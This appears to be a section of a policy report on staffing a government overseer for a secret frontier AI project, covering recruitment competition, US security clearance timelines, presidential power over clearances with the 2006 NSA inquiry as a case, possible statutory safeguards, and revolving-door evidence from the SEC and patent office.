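UK AISI has recruited people from leading companies while advertising a top salary of £145,000, so experts do not choose jobs on pay alone. Salvador and colleagues point out that many top AI researchers choose an employer partly for its mission. Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though filling in a form takes little effort and few of those people can have trained a frontier model.

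AI companies compete on mission too. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would react if the company gave up its AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy, and said he wanted both to do good and to build a lasting business. Anthropic offers someone like him the chance to do both, so the overseer would have to persuade him that he could do more good by checking the project from outside, for a fraction of the money.

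Access to unreleased models is less of an attraction for company researchers because they already have it. It would become an advantage if the project pulled well ahead of the companies, because then only the project's staff and the overseer's could study the most capable systems. The overseer's staff could also influence very important decisions. They might tell a president or a congressional committee that a training run should stop, which a junior researcher at a company seldom gets to do.

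Secrecy makes the overseer's jobs less attractive. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and someone who spends four years on classified work may have nothing to show the next employer. That loss is like a further pay cut, and it is worst for young people who have yet to make their names. The overseer could reduce it by letting staff spend a fixed share of their time, perhaps one day in five, on unclassified research. It would then need 100 specialists to get the classified work of 80.

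Private auditors will soon be competing for the same people. Six companies promised external audits in a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, and an Illinois law will require such audits from 2028. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Audit firms may well be the overseer's most direct rivals, because they offer similar work, can pay whatever their clients' fees allow rather than keep to the federal pay ceiling, can hire foreigners, and can have recruits at work within weeks, with no wait for a clearance.

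The audit firms could eventually help the overseer, because they will train people to examine models they did not build. The overseer needs people with this experience, and hardly anyone has it today. An overseer that started hiring in 2027 would find few of them, while one that started in 2030 would have more to choose from but would have to outbid their employers.

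## How many experts can be cleared, and how fast?

An American overseer should expect a Top Secret clearance to take five to six months on average, and much longer for some of its best candidates. The government refuses few applicants, so the number of experts the overseer could get cleared depends mostly on how many are citizens and willing to go through the process.

### Who could get a clearance

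Perry Russell-Hunter heads the Pentagon office that reviews a contractor's case before the government can deny or revoke a clearance. In March 2026 he told an advisory committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

That rate is probably too high for AI researchers. It includes people who already had a clearance and were up for review, and it leaves out those who never applied because they expected trouble. Others are put off by the process itself. The senior officials in charge of vetting reform admit in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that many otherwise qualified candidates have passed up government work to avoid it.

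The citizenship requirement is a harder limit, and the share of frontier researchers who are citizens is the least reliable number in any estimate of the pool. Clearance statistics don't help because they exclude non-citizens. Estimating citizenship from country of birth or first degree would give too low a figure, because many immigrants later naturalise. American employers record each recruit's citizenship or immigration status when they check the right to work, so Congress could get a better figure by asking the AI companies for an anonymous count.

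Until someone does that, the best available method is to try a range of assumptions. If 40% to 60% of the 2,000 experts in the earlier illustration are citizens, and the government would approve 80% to 98% of those citizens, between 640 and about 1,180 people could get a clearance. On these assumptions, better information about citizenship would help most, because raising the share of citizens from 40% to 60% increases the total by half, while raising the approval rate from 80% to 98% increases it by less than a quarter.

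For citizens, the details of a researcher's life are more likely to cause delay than refusal. Investigators may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family, according to a former CIA executive in *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* (Homeland Security News Wire). A naturalised American with parents in China has to convince the adjudicator that nobody could use the parents to pressure the applicant. Debt is the usual financial concern, but a researcher with shares in several start-ups may just have a lot to document. Adjudicators also consider how recently an applicant used drugs and whether they admit it.

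For a British overseer, the usual ten-year residence requirement for Developed Vetting may matter more than processing time. A researcher who came to Britain at 22 for a master's degree would usually not meet it until 32, but an AI company could employ them for most of that decade.

### How long each stage takes

The table shows average times for an initial Top Secret clearance. The industry column covers contractors' staff and uses figures that DCSA presented in summer 2026, as reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The government-wide column covers July to September 2025 and comes from an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's progress report.

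| Stage | Industry, summer 2026 (all cases) | Government-wide, summer 2025 (fastest 90%) | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 168 days | 45 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 40 days | 15 days |
| End to end | 243 days | 220 days | 75 days |

A Secret clearance took industry staff 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. The government-wide average was 109 days, and the goal is 40.

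The stage goals for Top Secret add up to 65 days, not 75. The other ten may be for filling in the application, time the government has not always counted. Officials at five agencies told GAO that applicants usually take three to ten days to complete the form and another two to five to correct any errors. DCSA found mistakes in 5% of applications, while the US Agency for International Development found them in half. An overseer could save its recruits some time by paying one experienced person to check every form before it is submitted.

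The overseer's own staff would be federal employees, so government-wide figures are the better guide for them. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, so those employees need not join the contractors' queue. Outside testers under contract to the overseer would probably have to join it, so for a small overseer that relied on such firms, the industry average would be the better planning figure.

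### Why the published figures disagree

Official averages for what sounds like the same thing range from about two months to eight. All the figures below are for initial cases.

| What the figure measures | Period | Top Secret level | Secret level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, end to end, all cases | Summer 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Industry, end to end, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
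| Government-wide, end to end, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
| Government-wide, end to end, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| DCSA, investigation only, all cases | April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| DCSA, investigation only, fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days |

The second row comes from ClearanceJobs and the third from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. They give the fairest comparison because they cover the same months and use the same method. Industry clearances took 22 days longer than the government-wide average at Top Secret level and 64 days longer at Secret level. That average appears to include contractors, so federal employees were probably cleared even faster.

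Until 2026 the government measured only the fastest 90% of cases, following a standard that Congress set in 2004. It is now switching to all cases, which makes the averages longer even if nothing has slowed down. The last two rows of the table also make it possible to work out how slow the slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations were. If *s* is their average,

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × *s* = 82

and *s* comes to about 217 days, for the investigation alone. AI researchers are more likely than most applicants to fall into this group, because so many of them have studied abroad, worked with foreign colleagues or have family in other countries. An overseer that planned around the average could find that several of its most experienced recruits were still waiting after a year.

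The five-to-six-month estimate at the start of this section comes from the same data. The Performance Accountability Council projected a government-wide average of 146 days for April to June 2026, again for the fastest 90% of cases. Including the slowest cases lengthened the average investigation by 22%. If including them lengthens the whole process by the same percentage, the average rises from 146 days to nearly 180.

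Some of the older figures are also wrong. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. For most of these, DCSA had removed the slowest tenth of cases separately for each stage as well as for the whole process, so its averages came from four different groups of people. From 2020 to 2024, this made the process look faster than it was. At one agency, the official average for initiation was 28 days and the correct one was 36. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress that the average time for a Top Secret clearance rose from 127 days in late 2022 to 206 in early 2025, against an older goal of 114. DCSA corrected its method in October 2024, which could explain part of that rise.

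In spring 2026 the Performance Accountability Council announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade, with Top Secret cases taking 57 days "by the end of the quarter". Its next progress report gave 90 days for the same quarter. The lower figure may cover only the quarter's last few weeks, but an overseer that used it in a hiring plan would underestimate investigation time by more than a month.

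### How the backlog fell while waits stayed long

DCSA's backlog of unfinished investigations fell from about 259,000 in September 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026, but applicants saw little benefit for much of that time. Between spring and summer 2025, the backlog fell by a fifth while the average end-to-end time for Top Secret cases rose from 201 days to 220.

One reason is that a case enters the average only when it closes. Suppose an office closes ten cases a month, each 100 days old, and one month also closes five that are 500 days old. Its backlog shrinks faster that month, but its average rises from 100 days to 233. The Performance Accountability Council gave this explanation at the end of 2025 and predicted an improvement. The average fell to 148 days at the start of 2026.

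Some of the backlog had also simply moved from investigation to adjudication. The completed investigations left DCSA's adjudicators with their own backlog by March 2026, made up of 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level cases. A DCSA official expected a marked improvement by the following quarter. In the summer figures for industry, adjudication still took longer than investigation, although the change of method makes it hard to tell whether things had improved.

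The investigation backlog is growing again. It reached 121,000 in June 2026 by one official count and more than 152,000 by another, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Part of the increase comes from the reform, which replaced re-checks of cleared staff every few years with continuous monitoring. Each alert may need an investigator, and these follow-up cases tripled in three months, from 9,000 to 27,000. An overseer founded in 2027 might therefore face longer waits than the figures from early 2026 suggest.

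### Energy Department clearances

The Energy Department, which grants the Q clearance, has tended to process clearances faster than the government as a whole. In early 2023, it took 109 days to process an initial Top Secret-level clearance, compared with a government-wide average of 128, according to ClearanceJobs. Two years later, its initial Secret-level cases took 96 days, compared with 122 across the government, judging by ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

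The Q figure, however, is too old to plan around. The department also handles far fewer people. It made only 3,139 decisions in that quarter of 2023, and a secret AI project might bring in thousands of applicants at once.

The same article reports that Top Secret reinvestigations took the department 239 days. The department now reinvestigates people only when continuous monitoring turns up something questionable, so nearly all of these cases are difficult. New recruits can expect a shorter wait.

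### Compartments, polygraphs and secure rooms

These averages exclude the time needed to gain access to a compartment. At a meeting in March 2026, contractors complained that the military services' process for granting access to Sensitive Compartmented Information had been inefficient for more than a year. A Pentagon official said at the meeting that an Air Force pilot scheme had cut processing times by 60% to 80% and saved about $100 million a year in lost working time, so most of the delay seems to have been avoidable. The meeting's minutes don't give processing times in days, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how long this step would take.

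Polygraph tests, which the CIA requires of its applicants, are equally hard to plan for. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many candidates wait six months to a year for a clearance, or longer for Top Secret. Not every agency uses the test. Whether the overseer's staff had to take one might depend on who controlled the compartment, and an intelligence agency running the project would be more likely to require it.

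Cleared staff also need an approved room to read classified files in. Contractors reported that approval of secure facilities takes 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the average clearance. If the overseer doesn't look for offices until it has hired its first experts, they could be cleared before they have anywhere to work. It could borrow rooms from the project in the meantime, but its staff would then be discussing their doubts about the project in the project's building.

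### Ways to shorten the wait

The easiest measure is to let people start work before the final decision. Agencies can make a preliminary determination that someone is trustworthy enough to begin, based on the application form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. In spring 2026 the preliminary determination took about 24 days for high-risk posts. Roughly 80% of people going through vetting start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data.

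A recruit with a preliminary determination can go on the payroll but cannot see classified material. At the DNFSB's average of $263,000 a year for pay and benefits, 146 days of waiting would cost about $105,000 per recruit. That is worth paying if the recruit would otherwise go to a company that can hire in a week. The overseer would need to give recruits real work, such as building tests on commercial models, because a good researcher will not spend five months on induction courses. It would also have to accept that a few will fail the full investigation after months on its staff.

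Interim clearances go further and give access to secrets while the investigation continues. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access, including access to compartmented information, for up to six months so that new officials could start work. One of his closest aides then worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, according to a press account cited by Homeland Security News Wire. She has since received a clearance. She may not have held one of the interim clearances, but her case shows how easily the promised investigation can be delayed once a person is already at work.

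The average case also takes about six months. The slowest tenth of investigations last longer than that before adjudication begins, so a specialist with complicated foreign ties could lose access halfway through a review. And if someone with an interim clearance leaked secrets from the project, the project's managers would have a strong argument for shutting the overseer out. It would be safer to reserve interim clearances for a few founding staff with simple histories, and to start their investigations on the day the clearances are issued.

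Hiring people who already hold a clearance is by far the fastest route. Within the Defense Department, accepting an existing clearance took 40 days on average in 2019 and now takes one or two days. Figures for moves between departments are much less reliable. The Energy Department may also conduct an additional review for certain projects, and an unresolved alert from continuous monitoring can block a transfer. Contractors say they get no reliable estimate of how long these alerts take to resolve.

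The drawback of this route is that it narrows the pool of candidates. People with current clearances come largely from defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors, and in time will also come from the project itself. If an overseer rushed to fill its first 30 posts this way, it could end up with few people who had trained a large model, and even fewer who had never worked for the organisations around the project.

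The overseer could also ask for priority. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop, so 80 specialists would be about one case in 1,800, and moving them to the front would barely affect anyone else. But others would ask for priority too, surely including the project itself. The backlog grew in 2026 partly because of a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, some of them for "mission-critical functions".

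Priority would have to cover adjudication as well as investigation, or cases would be investigated quickly and then wait for a decision. It also can't speed up work that depends on other people, such as tracing a former landlord in Toronto. Investigators might respond to pressure by asking fewer questions, and the time saved would not justify that risk when the overseer's staff will read the project's most sensitive files.

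### Limited access for non-citizens

An overseer might qualify for the Energy Department's rare exception for non-citizens more easily than most employers would. If only a few dozen people in the world were expert in some method of inspecting a model's internals, the overseer might well find no qualified American who was available.

Even so, the exception would probably help with only a handful of people. The managers of a secret project would be reluctant to let a foreign citizen into its compartment, particularly if they thought they were racing that person's country. A specialist with limited access would also see only part of the evidence, and if the project chose which part, it could leave out whatever was awkward. The overseer's own cleared staff should choose instead, so they need to know enough about the specialist's field to recognise what matters.

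### Whether reform will help in time

The government has been trying to fix these delays since 2018 through a programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which was due to finish in 2026 and is now due in September 2028. Much of the programme's delay comes from a new computer system for background investigations, which the Pentagon originally expected to complete in 2019. According to Czyz, the Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors up to 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. At least 46% of the milestones that depend on the system slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

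The reforms that already work help most with simple cases. Automated adjudication approved more than 102,000 people in 2025 and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per person. But the rules introduced by early 2026 covered Secret-level cases and some posts that need no clearance, not the Top Secret cases that would matter most to an overseer.

DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours, as DiMolfetta reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). An official described a system that makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human. The average Top Secret investigation still took 82 days in the quarter when he said this, so the hours presumably refer to particular steps. AI may well speed up record checks, but an investigator still has to interview people who know the applicant, and researchers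 with friends and relatives in several countries will benefit least.

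## Who decides whether the overseer's staff are cleared?

In the United States the president has final authority over who sees classified information, and would also run the project. A White House that disliked an inquiry could obstruct it without changing the overseer's legal powers. It could refuse to clear the staff assigned to the inquiry, leave their applications pending, or clear them but keep them out of the project's compartment. Outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one, because a Top Secret clearance normally takes five to six months.

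### The surveillance inquiry of 2006

A lack of security clearances has ended a government investigation before. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was monitoring international communications of people in the United States without warrants. The following month Representative Maurice Hinchey and three other members of Congress asked the Justice Department's internal ethics unit, the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), to examine the role of the department's lawyers. OPR opened an investigation by early February but never got to read the files. It learned on 9 May that its request for clearances had failed and closed the case the next day, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006).

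Two senior officials said OPR wanted only classified material that the department's own lawyers had already received when they approved the programme, such as internal memos and legal opinions, according to Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006). OPR's head, H. Marshall Jarrett, told his superiors that nobody had blocked an OPR investigation in the office's 31 years, and that it had often handled information classified at the highest levels.

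The public did not learn who had made the decision until ten weeks later, in July, when Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that President Bush had made it himself (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Blocked Internal Justice Probe of Wiretaps*). Gonzales said the programme's security required a strict limit on how many people had access for "non-operational reasons". The White House added that government lawyers already reviewed the programme every 45 days.

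The White House did not apply this limit evenly. Jarrett complained that a large team investigating the leak to the newspaper had received its clearances promptly. Lawyers defending the programme in court had also been cleared, and the administration had briefed members of a civil liberties board. Gonzales also had a personal interest in the outcome. According to HuffPost, he kept advising Bush about the inquiry after learning that his own conduct would be central to it. The inquiry ended shortly after Jarrett said he wanted to interview two senior lawyers who had clashed with Gonzales over the programme's legality. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove why Bush refused the clearances.

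Pressure from Congress did not reverse the refusal. The Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Arlen Specter, and its senior Democrat, Patrick Leahy, demanded the clearances in letters to Gonzales sent on the day of the closure and the day after (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006). In the House, Hinchey proposed a resolution requesting the documents behind the refusal, but the House Judiciary Committee recommended against it. The committee argued that OPR might have no need to know about the surveillance, because its job was to investigate lawyers' misconduct, not to judge the legality of a Defense Department programme. The same argument could be made against an AI overseer with a vaguely worded mandate.

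Bush reversed his decision and allowed the clearances in November 2007, four days after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales as attorney general (Shane, 2007, *Bush Allows Clearances for N.S.A. Inquiry*). The inquiry had lost 18 months, and emptywheel's *Working thread on warrantless wiretapping IG report* (2009) noted that it was still unfinished in July 2009. An AI overseer that regained access after 18 months would probably be studying models the project had already retired.

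The committee's dissenting members pointed out that nobody had explained whether OPR's lawyers had failed to get a clearance or had been cleared and then kept out of this one programme. Jarrett's account of the office's earlier work suggests the second. If so, the lawyers' trustworthiness was not the problem, and faster or fairer vetting would not have helped.

### What the courts will review

OPR's lawyers would have had little hope in court because of the case of Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, had not disclosed two earlier gun convictions, and had admitted to past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

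In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the Navy was justified in refusing an employee a security clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had in fact refused one, whether it had followed the required procedure, and whether it could have moved the employee to a job that was not sensitive.

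The Court's constitutional reason was that the president's power to control secrets comes mainly from his role as commander in chief, so it does not depend on a grant from Congress. Its practical reason was that a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do under pressure, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to second-guess that prediction. Officials are supposed to refuse a clearance when in doubt, but the board made agencies prove their case on the balance of the evidence, which would have pushed officials towards approval.

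The opinion leaves an opening for Congress, since it says courts are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the case was originally about how to read a statute, and that officials have since cited it to support much broader presidential powers. If he is right, Congress has room to write special clearance rules for an overseer. But a president could readily use the opinion's language about the commander in chief to argue that such rules were unconstitutional, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

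Lower courts still follow *Egan*. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints. An overseer's employee who suspected a deliberate delay would be making much the same claim.

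### Revocations since 2025

A president can also take away someone's clearance. In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of several named people, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. The director of national intelligence announced another 37 revocations that August.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list who represents whistleblowers, sued over the revocation of his clearance. In December 2025 a federal judge called the revocation "retribution" and ordered the government to restore the clearance (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The government complied but appealed, and left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons. In May 2026, in a separate appeal over executive orders against large law firms, a government lawyer argued that a president could revoke a person's clearance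 because of their race, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026).

Zaid's case shows that a judge will sometimes step in despite *Egan*. But he specialises in this area of law, and it still took him nine months to get an order. If the overseer's only interpretability researcher lost access a week before a decision on a training run, a court victory the following year would come too late to affect that decision.

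The case of former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall is closer to an overseer's work. He told newspapers he was concerned by how quickly the government had modified a jet donated by Qatar for the president's use. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked his access, saying he had disclosed classified information. Kendall denies this and plans to sue, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). His lawyer, Zaid, says the Pentagon has not identified the information and skipped the written statement of reasons that contractors normally receive and can answer.

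The public cannot tell who is right, because any proof would be classified. An expert who warned that the project was rushing a training run could face the same accusation and have no way to rebut it in public. The two cases show what a president can do, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen to an inspector, because neither Zaid nor Kendall was inspecting a secret programme.

### Access at the nuclear weapons sites

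The Energy Department sets its own rules for dealing with the DNFSB. The current version, Order 140.1A of June 2020, covers how the department's staff and contractors communicate with the board. A DNFSB engineer who needs a Q authorisation to see weapons information presumably has to get it from the department the board oversees.

The Department of Energy (2026) reported to Congress that it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in fiscal 2025, in response to 181 requests. These figures do not show what the department withheld or how long the board waited. The board was still complaining of restricted access in July 2026, and according to GAO, it cannot hold a hearing on the matter while it has only one member.

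An overseer's statute should therefore not let the project write the access rules. The project should be consulted because it knows best which of its records are sensitive, but someone else needs to settle disputes.

### Safeguards Congress could write

Security is a serious reason to leave clearance decisions to the executive. Every additional person with access is another possible leak, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a spy has copied them. The government may also have good reason to distrust a particular recruit but be unable to explain it without exposing an informant. The first argument is weaker, because if several thousand people worked on the project, 80 inspectors would add only a few per cent. A sensible law would let the government exclude an individual but not the overseer as a whole. If it refused one specialist in cyber attacks, for example, it would have to clear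 another.

**Adjudication by a third agency** would protect the overseer from hostile project managers by taking the decision away from them. If the Pentagon ran the project, the Energy Department could decide on the overseer's staff, and the Pentagon could submit evidence about a candidate but not choose. However, the adjudicator would know less about the spies targeting the project, and whoever controlled the compartment could still keep a cleared person out. The president could also still give the third agency orders, so this safeguard would not have saved the 2006 inquiry, which the president stopped himself.

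**Statutory deadlines** would make it harder for the government to stall. OPR began asking in January 2006 and was refused in May. Thirty days might be reasonable for deciding on compartment access for someone who already has a Top Secret clearance. A deadline for the clearance itself would have to be much longer, to allow for the slowest investigations. The government could still refuse on the last day or ignore the deadline, as it can with the deadline for nominating DNFSB members.

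There therefore needs to be a consequence for missing the deadline. Congress could forbid the project to start its next large training run until the overseer had a minimum number of people with full access. The project's managers would then want the clearances done quickly. They could still cite an emergency and ask for a waiver, and Congress might well grant one in a real race with another country. Automatic approval after the deadline would be dangerous, because it would admit the people whose cases were too complicated to finish in time.

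**Access written into law** would address the House committee's 2006 objection. Under the statute, the overseer's staff would have a need to know the project's training plans, test results and incident logs, in whatever compartment the project keeps them. Without that last clause, the project could move a troublesome model into a new compartment that the law did not cover.

Congress did something similar with the surveillance programme. A 2008 law required the inspectors general of five agencies to review it, and their report (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009) came out in July 2009, while OPR was still working. The comparison somewhat overstates what the law achieved, because the inspectors general worked inside the agencies concerned, the Justice Department's had been investigating since about 2006, and the programme was no longer secret. A president could also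 claim that the Constitution overrides any such law. And blanket access would be poor security, because someone who studies a model's internals doesn't need to know which intelligence sources supplied its training data.

**Sending legislators written reasons** for refusing a clearance would be the easiest safeguard to defend on security grounds, because a few senior members of the intelligence committees could receive them in secret. In 2006 the explanation came only after a public hearing, and a House committee declined to ask for the documents. An automatic notice to both parties would not depend on the majority's willingness to ask. But the president could satisfy the rule with one sentence about national security, and the notice would not restore anyone's access. It would mainly help legislators spot patterns, such as three refusals in a row for the same kind of specialist.

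These measures should cover revocations as well as first applications. Since *Egan* lets a reviewer check whether an agency followed its procedures, the statute could entitle the overseer's staff to written reasons and an internal appeal. *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order making the CIA let certain fired officers appeal internally, although that case was about dismissals, not clearances. The overseer should also keep paying anyone who loses access and give them unclassified work until the appeal ends. Egan lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance, and an inspector who expected to lose their job along with their clearance would have a strong reason to write a gentler report.

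Of the four options, a legal right of access would be the most effective, provided the project could not begin its next large training run until it had granted that access. A president could still defy the requirement, but only by breaking a specific law, and the overseer could report the violation to Congress without revealing anything about the models.

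## Does the revolving door weaken oversight?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the organisations it oversees. Its effect on oversight seems to depend on what helps staff get their next job. American patent examiners have been lenient towards firms that later hired them, while SEC lawyers who left for law firms that specialise in defending clients had been tougher than their colleagues. An AI overseer has more reason to worry than the patent office or the SEC, because the one project it oversees would also be among its staff's most likely future employers.

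### How a job move could change an inspector's work

An inspector who hopes to join the project might avoid annoying its managers. An unspoken expectation of a job can have the same effect as a secret deal. Researchers call this behavior rent seeking, and they use the term regulatory capture when an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates.

The hope of a job with the project could also make an inspector stricter. This is the human capital hypothesis: if the project hires people for their expertise, finding a real flaw in its safety case is a good way to get noticed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) discusses a less welcome version, "regulatory schooling", in which staff favour complicated rules because employers will later pay for people who understand them. An overseer's staff might likewise prefer elaborate tests that only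 they know how to pass.

A third effect comes from people's previous jobs. A recruit from an AI company knows how people train current models, which the overseer badly needs. But they may also have absorbed the company's assumptions about which tests are good enough, and may keep those assumptions even if they own no shares in the company and don't want to return to it.

### Evidence that leavers are tougher

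The best evidence for the human capital hypothesis comes from the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally.

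SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of firms, ranked by how much they specialised in SEC cases, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. More able lawyers may simply get better results and better job offers, although the pattern survived controls for education and experience. There were also signs of leniency, on some measures, among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, possibly because contacts count for more than skill in those jobs.

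The study covers only cases in which the SEC has already filed charges, and a lawyer who wanted to do someone a favour could more easily drop the matter earlier. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this by examining cases with heavy media coverage, which are harder to drop quietly, and found no difference. At an AI overseer, the early stage is when inspectors decide which logs to request and which tests to run, and the SEC data don't cover comparable decisions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff moves inconclusive.

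Lucca and colleagues studied about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators and found that slightly more regulators left for the private sector when their agencies were being strict. They estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in severe enforcement actions in a state went with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in the share leaving each year, from an average of 3.5%. If regulators won banking jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave during strict periods. The researchers call their test somewhat naive, since totals cannot show whether an individual regulator did a bank a favour. Banks under pressure may also hire more regulators simply because they need people who understand the rules.

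### Evidence of favouritism

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner can't easily choose a favoured firm's strongest cases.

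Patent examiners who later left granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them. They were also 6.2% to 11% more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which suggests they were keeping several job options open. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. Personal friendships would not easily explain all of these findings together.

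The leniency seems to have lowered patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Senior examiners have to review junior colleagues' decisions, but they have heavy caseloads and mostly approve those decisions without close scrutiny. An overseer could have the same problem if its safeguard were a busy manager's signature.

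Some federal staff value their next job enough to give up pay for it. Senior officials whose basic pay reaches a set threshold face a one-year restriction after they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which reports using data on 22 million federal employees, found unusual clusters of employees paid just below that threshold in 35 agencies. About 31% of staff in those agencies gave up pay to stay under it, losing $11,000 on average, and some did so by turning down promotions. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and the cluster there appeared only afterwards.

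The same agencies imposed 51% fewer paperwork rules than others, which is consistent with regulatory capture. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that agencies with clusters differ from the rest in many ways. Their study is strong evidence that regulators plan for outside jobs, but much weaker evidence that this makes them lenient.

### What recruits bring with them

Newcomers can be biased even when they have nothing to gain. A 2026 study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, summarised in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, examined SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. A reviewer who used to work for Deloitte, for instance, was less likely to spot an error in accounts that Deloitte had audited. The bias faded as reviewers spent more years at the SEC.

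deHaan and colleagues found no such difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and other lawyers, though they had data on only 195 pairings of lawyer and case. The tasks also differ. The lawyers were prosecuting misconduct that somebody had already found, whereas the accountants had to notice the error themselves. An overseer's staff would mostly do the second kind of work.

Recruits are most biased in their first years, when their knowledge is also most current. If the overseer kept a former OpenAI researcher away from OpenAI's methods for three years, much of that person's knowledge would be out of date by the end. Pairing each newcomer with a reviewer from another background would be better. The overseer could also occasionally plant known errors in practice files to see who misses them.

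### Why the studies disagree

The patent and SEC studies could both be right, because they measure different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions across firms, while deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another. Someone can be generally tougher than their colleagues and still go easy on one favoured employer.

Employers also hire for different reasons. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to build such a case, and it can use court records to find that person. A patent firm benefits each time an examiner grants one of its applications, and the examiner can see the firm's name on the correspondence. An AI inspector would have no public record to show outside employers, and the project's managers would be best placed to judge the inspector's work. Some managers would want to hire an inspector who found a dangerous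 flaw, but one whose training run had stopped for three months because of the inspector might not.

Tabakovic and Wollmann detected leniency by comparing how an inspector treats different firms, which an overseer with only one project to inspect could not do. A single large employer can also build a reputation for hiring lenient inspectors. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue from a mathematical model that a company may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes, because hiring is public and shows other regulators that the company rewards leniency. If the project hired three friendly inspectors in a row, which could be legal, the rest of the overseer's staff would notice.

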